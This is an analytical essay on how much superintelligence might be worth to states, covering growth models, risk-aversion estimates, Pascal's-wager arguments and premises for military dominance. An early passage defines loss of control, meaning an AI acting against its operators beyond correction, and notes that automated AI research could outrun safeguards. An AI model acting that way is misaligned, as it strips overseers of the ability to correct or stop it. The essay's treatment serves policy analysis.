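# The strategic value of superintelligence to states, and the advice given to governments

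## What superintelligence is, and how governments came to plan for it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it, and researchers disagree about whether anybody will soon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. Writers on strategy often switch between the two terms, partly because many of them expect AGI to become superintelligence within a few years or even months. Since about 2024, a growing number of them have argued that superintelligence would be so valuable to the state that controls it that governments must plan for it before it exists. They disagree sharply about what the plan should be.

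Three other terms are common. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Strategists often discuss it because it consists of chips and buildings, which a state can count, embargo or bomb. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A society might come to depend so heavily on automated decisions that switching them off would ruin it, or one person might deliberately release a dangerous system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI research, which could outrun the safeguards if machines take it over.

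### How AI could speed up its own improvement

At present people do AI research, with growing help from machines. They think up better training methods, test them on large numbers of chips and keep what works. If a company trains a model that can do this work as well as its staff, it can then run thousands of copies, because training is the expensive part. The copies find better methods, which make the next model more capable, cheaper to run, or both. The same chips can then do more and better research, so the next improvements come sooner. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress keeps speeding up.

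Hendrycks and his co-authors put numbers on the idea. Take one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and copy it 10,000 times. On paper that is the labour of a million researchers. They then ask what would happen if all this labour made progress only ten times faster, and the answer is still a decade of AI development in a year. (The drop from a million workers to a factor of ten concedes a great deal to bottlenecks, which makes the example more believable than it first looks.)

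*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the cycle would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort yielded at least a doubling of software performance, over many doublings. Otherwise, the first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the second, the second might improve the third by a factor of only 1.5, and the acceleration would end.

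In a toy model of this threshold, the stock of chips is fixed, AIs do all the research, and each doubling of total research effort to date brings *r* doublings of software performance. The first doubling of performance takes twelve months. If *r* is 2, the next three take about eight and a half months, six months, and a little over four months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes twelve months. If *r* is one half, the second takes two years and the third takes four. A fairly modest difference in *r* therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown, and nobody has measured *r* for fully automated AI research.

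The Forethought paper puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even, based on data from several kinds of software in which doubling the effort has generally more than doubled performance. The data don't seem to support a stronger conclusion. People improved that software while their supply of compute was also growing, so the figures may overstate what extra effort could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Any loop must eventually level off, but the limit could be far away. By one rough measure in the paper, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

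The paper's wider forecast, that AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, does not depend on the loop. Each year, the compute available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends let the "population" of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Once AI contributes as much to research as humans do, total research effort should therefore rise sharply even if the AIs become no more capable. The obvious objection is that much research depends on slow physical work, such as drug trials, or on laboratory equipment. The paper replies that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while the slower fields lag, and that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. This reply works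 better for the average across all technology than for any particular device, since a state that wants a new way of finding submarines still has to build it and test it at sea.

### Why a state might care

The argument for planning depends on two claims, that superintelligence is coming and that the state holding it could dominate the others. Either could be wrong even if the other is right. Superintelligence might arrive but reach every major power within months, through theft, publication or parallel work, and leave the balance of power roughly where it was. Or the claim about power might be correct, but nobody manages to build superintelligence. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but "is not a given". For those who accept both claims, the attraction is clear. Hendrycks and colleagues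 describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, so its owner would gain a stream of new weapons instead of a single one. Some of the worry applies even without superintelligence. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans. Such a model would need to be superhuman at only one thing, yet it might find enough holes in an enemy's computer defences to allow a crippling first strike.

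### From a mathematician's speculation to an executive order

The idea took about sixty years to reach heads of government.

- 1965: The British mathematician I. J. Good argues that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and coins "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination.
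- July 2017: China's State Council adopts a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts AGI around 2027 and a US government project to build superintelligence.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.
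- March 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues publish "Superintelligence Strategy" and propose that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.
- September 2026: President Trump orders US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

China's 2017 plan covers AI as an industry and a tool of government. Superintelligence is not among its targets, though American writers often cite the plan as the start of a race. The Commission wrote of AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe its proposal as a project to build superintelligence, another case of one term replacing the other, this time in a discussion of national policy.

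The American order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, has made the vocabulary more confusing by giving "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set, so a program that suggests films would qualify. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could write into statute. Meanwhile, an American official who promises to lead the world in Super Intelligence may mean a chatbot, a missile-guidance system or the hypothetical machine that Bostrom wrote about. The strategic argument depends on the older, stricter meaning of the word.

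### Where AI stands in late 2026

In that stricter sense, superintelligence has not arrived, but machines now do well on long tasks whose results a computer can check. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (timed on skilled humans) that a model completes half the time. In January METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's staff added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of the best models at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on the open-ended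 tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's employees found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mathematics is the most favourable case, since software can verify a formal proof line by line. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported in late November that Anthropic's model Claude and a human collaborator had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The claim deserves caution until mathematicians have examined exactly what the software verified.

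Figures from inside the companies are more sobering. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put its agents' estimated success at 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and at 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the same data to estimate how long a task can be if the agent must succeed 80 percent of the time. His answer is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine at Google. Estimates that extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Some of that gap comes from how human time is measured, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a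 specialist working on familiar code can be up to ten times faster. The rest seems to come from the messiness of real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is consistent with this, noting that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. None of this rules out rapid change, and METR has estimated that Anthropic now improves its models at nearly double its earlier pace, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. But an agent that needs supervision every quarter of an hour is still far from able to run a research programme alone.

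### Who is planning, and who advises them

The United States and China dominate the field. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China had 15 percent; in 2024 American developers produced forty notable models, Chinese developers fifteen and European developers three. China's strength lies more in people, since it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that Trump created the force in October 2026 to keep America in the lead, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it.

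Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build frontier models, rather than the White House or the Pentagon. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Much of the advice to governments draws on the precedent of nuclear weapons, but the Manhattan Project belonged to the government from the start. Anyone who speaks of "the state that controls superintelligence" assumes that a government would control what a company on its soil had made. Relations between the American government and AI companies so far give little reason to take that control for granted. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. Segal allows that a company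 with superintelligence could try to seize power.

Middle powers are states with substantial wealth and capacity that do not build frontier models on the scale of the United States or China. They include Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and the European Union as a whole. Most hope to become indispensable in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres, or to gain more from using AI widely than others gain from inventing it. An intelligence explosion would make either outcome less likely. Segal warns that if frontier models begin to improve themselves and still need enormous amounts of compute, the middle powers may never catch up.

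Much of the advice comes from a small group of institutes. RAND, where Mitre is a vice president, is an American nonprofit that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace works on diplomacy and conflict. Forethought studies how the world might handle a very fast transition to advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, began with the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe and later moved into military strategy. Some of the advisers have run companies that build AI or supply its developers. Hendrycks wrote his paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was running Scale AI when the paper came out. Scale AI sold training data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon.

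## How much superintelligence could be worth

A state might want superintelligence for the wealth it would create, for power over other states, or for its effect on the long-run future of humanity. How much the power is worth depends on what rivals have. Economists and philosophers can roughly estimate the value of the wealth and the long-run future without knowing what rivals have, and their estimates range from a few percent of national income to infinity. Much of the range comes from different assumptions about discounting, bottlenecks and how much very rich people gain from more money.

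### Russell's $13,500 trillion

The most concrete estimate comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He set aside immortality and faster-than-light travel and asked what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a respectable living standard, which he took to be that of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion a year. Economists convert yearly income into a present value using a discount rate, the rate at which money counts for less the later it arrives. A constant income that lasts forever is worth the yearly amount divided by that rate. At 5 percent, the extra income is worth $13,480 trillion, which Russell rounds to $13,500 trillion.

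He offers this as the value of human-level AI, assuming that machines only do what people already know how to do, but more cheaply and on a larger scale. For example, ten people might one day manage a thousand self-driving taxis. The figure is therefore cautious as an estimate for superintelligence, but less cautious about timing, since it assumes the whole gain arrives at once. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives lower values for a gradual arrival: $9,400 trillion if the change takes ten years and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. Russell also admits that these are "made-up numbers" unless someone can explain how AI would raise living standards so far.

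The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. The same income is worth $33,700 trillion at 2 percent and $6,740 trillion at 10 percent. Ordinary growth matters less. Russell compares his rich world with one whose income stays at $76 trillion a year forever, but a world without advanced AI would presumably keep growing. If it grew at 2 percent a year, the estimate would fall by only about $1,000 trillion, because at a 5 percent discount rate income in the distant decades adds little to the total.

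But governments answer to their own citizens, and for some countries the gain is far smaller. Russell's $750 trillion is the income of a world in which everybody lives equally well, so most of the gain goes to people who are now poor. With the populations and national incomes of the late 2010s, an equal share for Americans would be about $32 trillion a year, compared with the $19 trillion or so they already had. Their gain is about 2 percent of Russell's total, or some $260 trillion after discounting. China's would be nearly a fifth of the total by the same arithmetic. Russell warns that countries may try to hoard the technology and its benefits. A country that succeeded would certainly get a larger share, but of a smaller total, because the estimate is so large only if the benefits reach nearly eight billion people.

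Some things also stay scarce no matter how productive machines become. Russell mentions land, raw materials and status, which is scarce because only 1 percent of people can be in the top 1 percent. A state that mainly wants to be ahead of its rivals has the same problem, because states can't all be ahead of each other.

### How growth models reach infinity

Other claims go well beyond a tenfold gain. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson collects promises of "radical abundance" and of living standards above those of today's richest nations. In some growth models, output becomes infinite at a definite date.

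In ordinary growth, output rises by a steady percentage each year and never becomes infinite, however long one waits. Suppose instead that a larger economy grows faster. The simplest version is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output, a is a constant and b measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds back into its growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, growth is steady. If b is above zero, growth keeps speeding up, and the solution is

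Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − bgt)^(1/b)

where g is the growth rate at the start. The bracket shrinks as time passes. When it hits zero, at t = 1/(bg), output is infinite. For an economy that starts at 3 percent growth, with b equal to 1, that takes 33 years.

For much of that time, growth looks fairly normal. Output doubles in the first 17 years, compared with 23 at a steady 3 percent. By year 25 it has quadrupled and is growing at 12 percent a year, and by year 30 it has risen tenfold and is growing at 30 percent. It then goes from that level to infinity in the last three years and four months. The date is also very sensitive to b, which nobody knows for an automated economy, and if b is 0.1, output takes 333 years to become infinite.

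A shortage of workers normally keeps b from rising above zero. A country can double its factories much faster than its population, so each new factory adds less than the one before. If AI and robots can do all the work, the economy can build its workers too. Doubling every input then doubles output, and the better technology that comes from extra research raises growth further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the physical side of this an industrial explosion, in which robots mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots without human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who wrote the paper, concede that today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, but they expect improvement, partly because mass production tends to make things cheaper. The price of solar panels per watt, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

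No real economy can have infinite output. Factories need energy and materials, computers give off heat, and nothing travels faster than light. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the room for growth is enormous but finite. I think the only sensible reading of a model that predicts infinite output in finite time is that growth speeds up until a limit missing from the equation stops it. The important questions are then what that limit is and whether it takes effect after a thousandfold expansion or before the first doubling.

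### Bottlenecks

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of such an acceleration. His model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Plentiful machines can take over from scarce workers if the elasticity is above one, but the scarce input limits growth if it is below one. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which the elasticity is 1.25, the supply of labour is constant and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up.

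Nordhaus derived six predictions from the theory and found that the data contradicted four of them. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was falling. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports his conclusion that no singularity is near, meaning none before 2100. The tests are good evidence against an acceleration that was under way when he wrote, but much weaker evidence about one that starts only when machines can replace most workers, because earlier data would show nothing unusual.

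More recent work assumes tasks are hard to substitute for one another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution well below one, so every task is essential and an endless supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links".

Suppose the elasticity is one half and AI makes half of all tasks (measured by their share of costs) free and unlimited. Output would only double. To get Russell's tenfold increase, AI would have to do the same for 90 percent of tasks, or 68 percent if all the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and were just as productive there. Either way, automating the last few tasks would raise output far more than automating the first few.

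Jones and Tonetti back this up with seventy years of American data. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do, and most of the benefit has come from handing them new tasks. Had the set of automated tasks stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in productivity. (One step needs caution. To measure which tasks were automated and when, they put the question to ChatGPT, and they describe the measurement as "heroic".)

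They then simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, and only once the last weak links are gone. This agrees with earlier work by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who found that bottlenecks could hold growth back but full automation of both production and research could make it explode. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its authors warn that the numbers may change.

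Estimates for the next few years are lower still. Acemoglu, whom Jones and Tonetti cite, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Bunel make different data choices and get 0.7. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI companies largely to the weak-links assumption. Some who take that assumption seriously still expect fast growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 percent, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones allows.

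As MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, fast progress in some fields of research can make up for slow progress in others. That doesn't work for economic output, because a country can't make up for a shortage of electricity with better mathematics. The objection that weak links hold back progress is therefore stronger against forecasts of sudden wealth than against forecasts of sudden inventions, which interest defence ministries most.

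The argument also depends on how much AI can do. Superintelligence, by definition, could do nearly all cognitive work, so the remaining weak links would be physical work and whatever people insist on having other people do. If robots also took over the physical work, there would be little reason left to expect slow growth. Until that happens, a state could run serious risks for modest gains. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at programming to hack the financial system long before that AI produced large economic gains.

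### Why infinite consumption need not have infinite value

In the most optimistic growth models, AI delivers infinite consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that whether this would justify any risk depends almost entirely on how fast extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty.

Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to describe how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When it is 1 (logarithmic, or "log", utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Wellbeing therefore has a ceiling when the coefficient is 2, but not when it is 1.

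To find the ceiling, Jones starts from the value of a year of life. American estimates put the value of saving a 40-year-old with forty years left to live at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. The simplest case is a single gamble, leaving out ordinary growth. Being dead has a wellbeing of 0, and consumption, c, is measured in multiples of today's American average. With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing is then 7 − 1/c. Today's average American is at 6, a tenfold rise in consumption would bring 6.9, and infinite consumption would bring 7.

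Infinite wealth therefore raises utility by one-sixth, from 6 to 7, while extinction reduces it to zero. If the chance of extinction is δ, the gamble is worth taking only when (1 − δ) × 7 is at least 6, which means δ can be at most 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. With log utility, infinite wealth gives infinite utility, so the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 100 percent. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature assumes a coefficient above 1.

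His fuller model allows for 2 percent growth without AI, which makes the safe option more attractive. It also allows AI to improve health. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
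| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Moving from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption barely changes the last two rows, but longer lives change them enormously, because additional years of life don't diminish in value the way additional dollars do. A government persuaded by these numbers would care much more about how soon a superintelligence programme could cure diseases than about how much it might add to national income.

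Even a society with log utility shouldn't always go ahead with AI. In a simpler version of the model, AI raises growth to 10 percent but carries a risk of extinction each year it runs. If that risk is 1 percent a year, the society should run the AI for forty years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of dying out, but if it is 2 percent, the society should switch the AI off immediately. Jones chose both rates as illustrations, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

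Rich and poor countries should also disagree about how much risk to accept. In the single gamble, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 29 percent, and someone who consumes twice the average only 7 percent. Population doesn't affect the calculation, so a government that counted only its own citizens would set the same limit as one that counted everybody. But it would also be risking the lives of people in countries that would have refused the gamble. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would regard extinction as worse, and would therefore set lower limits.

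### The argument from infinite expected value

A bolder argument does not depend on these estimates. There is some chance, perhaps a small one, that superintelligence would bring infinite value. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so any chance above zero of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. The losses from trying to build superintelligence are finite, even if they include a ruinous arms race, so a government should try however small the chance of success. Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning in the seventeenth century to recommend belief in God, since any chance of infinite happiness in heaven would outweigh every finite pleasure given up on Earth.

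Jones's result casts doubt on the premise that superintelligence could be infinitely valuable, because infinite consumption has infinite value only if wellbeing has no upper limit. A defender of the premise could base it instead on an unlimited number of future lives. For the sake of argument, we can assume the value is infinite.

The most damaging objection comes from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) that Pascal's reasoning fails to show that believing is better than not believing. Someone who tosses a coin and resolves to believe only if it lands heads has the same expected value as a believer, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true of someone who resolves to believe only if a lottery ticket wins. Even a person who ignores the question has some tiny chance of ending up a believer, so their expected value is infinite too.

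The same problem arises for governments. Suppose one state spends a trillion dollars on a crash programme, another funds a single graduate student, and a third bans AI research but admits that the ban might fail. Each policy has some chance of reaching the infinite prize, so each has infinite expected value. The argument was meant to show that a state should build superintelligence, but it can't rank the crash programme above the ban.

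Superintelligence could also bring unbounded losses. It might preserve a cruel dictatorship forever, or create suffering on a scale that no earlier technology allowed. Anyone who counts infinite gains at tiny probabilities has to count infinite losses the same way, and infinity minus infinity has no defined value. Denis Diderot made a related objection to Pascal's wager, that an imam could reason the same way. Similarly, someone who thinks an infinite future depends on never building superintelligence could use the same reasoning to argue against building it.

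Defenders can cite George Schlesinger's 1994 proposal that when several options have infinite expected value, one should pick the option most likely to deliver the prize. This rule is reasonable, and it ranks the crash programme above the graduate student. But it doesn't rank the crash programme above a slower, safer one, which might well be more likely to succeed. If infinite losses are also possible, Schlesinger's rule needs a further rule for weighing them against infinite gains.

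A more technical reply is to use mathematics in which half of infinity is smaller than infinity. Surreal numbers allow this, and so do schemes that compare infinite gains first and use finite ones only to break ties. Hájek considered repairs of this kind and found that they conflict with Pascal's belief that nothing could be better than salvation, because they allow one infinity to be larger than another. Believers in superintelligence have no such theological commitment, so the repair works better for them. But it ranks policies by their probability of success, so they still have to argue about how likely each policy is to succeed.

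The remaining option is to treat the prize as finite but astronomically large. Expected values can then rank policies, and the physical limits on growth no longer matter much. But a promise that is very unlikely to be kept can still have a high expected value if the reward is large enough, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a fantastic reward. When Pascal says he doesn't believe him, the mugger asks how strongly he disbelieves, then names a reward large enough to make up for it. By the same reasoning, a finance ministry would have to fund any contractor who promised a large enough payoff, however implausible the promise.

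Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a large enough prize outweigh any guaranteed benefit, however unlikely the prize. Most people find this absurd, and some would treat very small probabilities as zero, but the alternatives to fanaticism are uncomfortable too. Suppose someone gives up a guaranteed benefit for a 99 percent chance of one ten thousand times greater. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 540 million. Anyone who rejects this result has to say which trade was a mistake, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) uses reasoning of this kind to argue that fanaticism is the least bad option. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), also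 think that every option has a serious drawback, but they don't conclude that fanaticism is right.

I doubt that a government needs to settle this. The chance of superintelligence within a few decades may be well above one in a million, and if it is, planning for it is no more fanatical than insuring against fire. The objections apply to the much stronger claim that any chance at all would be enough to justify planning. Someone who makes that claim is no longer arguing that superintelligence is likely or that a particular policy would make it go well, which is what a government would want to know.

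### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that taking the long-run future seriously doesn't necessarily mean hurrying, though it begins with an argument for speed. If advanced technology would let people settle other stars, every second of delay wastes starlight that could have supported them. Bostrom conservatively estimates the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives per second, counting only ordinary biological humans and only our own supercluster of galaxies.

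Bostrom then compares the loss from delay with the loss if humanity dies out first. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. He concludes that someone who wants as much happiness as possible over the whole future should care far more about safety than speed.

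The conclusion depends on giving distant lives the same weight as present ones, which no finance ministry does. At Russell's 5 percent discount rate, delaying his $13,500 trillion by a year costs about $640 trillion. A ministry using that rate would wait a year only if doing so improved the chance of success by at least a twentieth, for example from 80 to 84 percent. Bostrom would wait for an improvement millions of times smaller. He and the ministry could agree on every technical fact and still give a government opposite advice about whether to wait.

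Bostrom also assumes that future people count even though they may never exist. Some philosophers think that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view delay does more harm, because about 60 million people die each year and some of them might have lived to benefit. Bostrom accepts that his conclusion would then need modifying. Jones finds that the effect of giving the future more weight depends on whether AI improves health. If AI brings infinite consumption but no health gains, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the future gets more weight. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation lives longer too. He shows that this result doesn't depend on a growing population, but it does depend on adding up years of life across people who have not yet been born.

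Bostrom's comparison depends on the probability that humanity reaches the long future and that this future is worth having, not on which country builds superintelligence. A government that appeals to that future to justify a race would have to show that racing raises this probability, perhaps because a rival would be more reckless or would make worse use of winning. If racing leaves less time for safety work, the same appeal counts against racing.

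## Whether it would give one state military dominance

A state is more likely to pursue superintelligence to gain power over its rivals than to benefit people who might live billions of years from now. The extreme version of that power is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Under this definition, a state could have the advantage and choose not to use it. The definition is also very demanding, since a state that could win any conventional war would not qualify if it still feared that a nuclear rival would destroy its cities.

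To conclude that superintelligence would let one state dominate the world, one has to accept five premises:

1. AI compresses decades of military research into a few years.
2. The state can quickly turn the results into working weapons and trained forces.
3. Those forces can defeat nuclear deterrence.
4. Rivals can't respond in time.
5. The state would use its advantage.

Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion about 33 percent likely. A one-in-three chance of world domination would matter to any defence ministry, but supporters often write with much more confidence than that. Smaller conclusions need fewer premises. For example, superintelligence might decide a war over Taiwan without any state overcoming nuclear deterrence.

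### From faster research to stronger forces

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers advancing military technology by a century in less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a far smaller lead mattered. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers against such defenses, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust, which Aschenbrenner counts as a lead of 20 to 30 years.

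The ground war in the 1991 Gulf War lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

The war is good evidence that a generation's lead in equipment can overwhelm a large army. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them for years, whereas a state that had just acquired superintelligence would be ahead mainly in ideas. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close much of this gap by building billions of drones. He also thinks the first superintelligences might be enough on their own, before anyone had deployed them widely, because they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, control smaller swarms of drones or design biological weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons,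 though, so the war is not evidence either way on whether a technological lead can overcome them.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates the same speed-up with submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The US Navy is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what anyone expected by the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues don't predict this outcome. Several of the national security experts they interviewed thought the harder problem would be getting armed forces to use AI at all. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an unprepared military to someone sitting in front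 of a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Software is the best candidate for rapid use, because a finished program doesn't need a factory. Mitre calls a capability a "wonder weapon" if it suddenly gives the first state to have it a decisive advantage. His example is a crippling cyber strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate through computer networks. The victim could still retaliate with missiles. He treats slower shifts as a separate problem, such as AI changing the contest between forces that hide and forces that search for them. In those cases, he says, the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it.

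The political scientist James Fearon explains why adoption is slow in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. An AI might have a good idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, agree on production methods and make thousands of small decisions about how units should use the drones. Different parts of an organisation want different things and withhold information from each other, and more intelligence doesn't remove those conflicts. Replacing both the workers and the soldiers with robots would remove many of them, but would first require building the robots.

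Fearon also guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers on an ordinary battlefield, since attackers have to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and more accurate weapons. If both sides had broken into each other's computers, neither could be sure that a complicated operation would work. But he thinks a state that could fix every vulnerability in its own systems while disabling its enemy's could do very well in a conventional war, at least for a while.

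### Ways past nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Fearon explains that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, and in an earlier age it would have been helpless against a great power without another's protection. Today no state can safely invade it. Fearon compares the old contests between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and contests between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win.

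To give one state military dominance, superintelligence would therefore have to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be difficult, but that new technologies might make it possible. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there are broadly three ways to do it. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. A state could also combine the three. A cyberattack that delayed retaliation would give it more time to find the rival's weapons, and with good missile defences it would not need to find them all.

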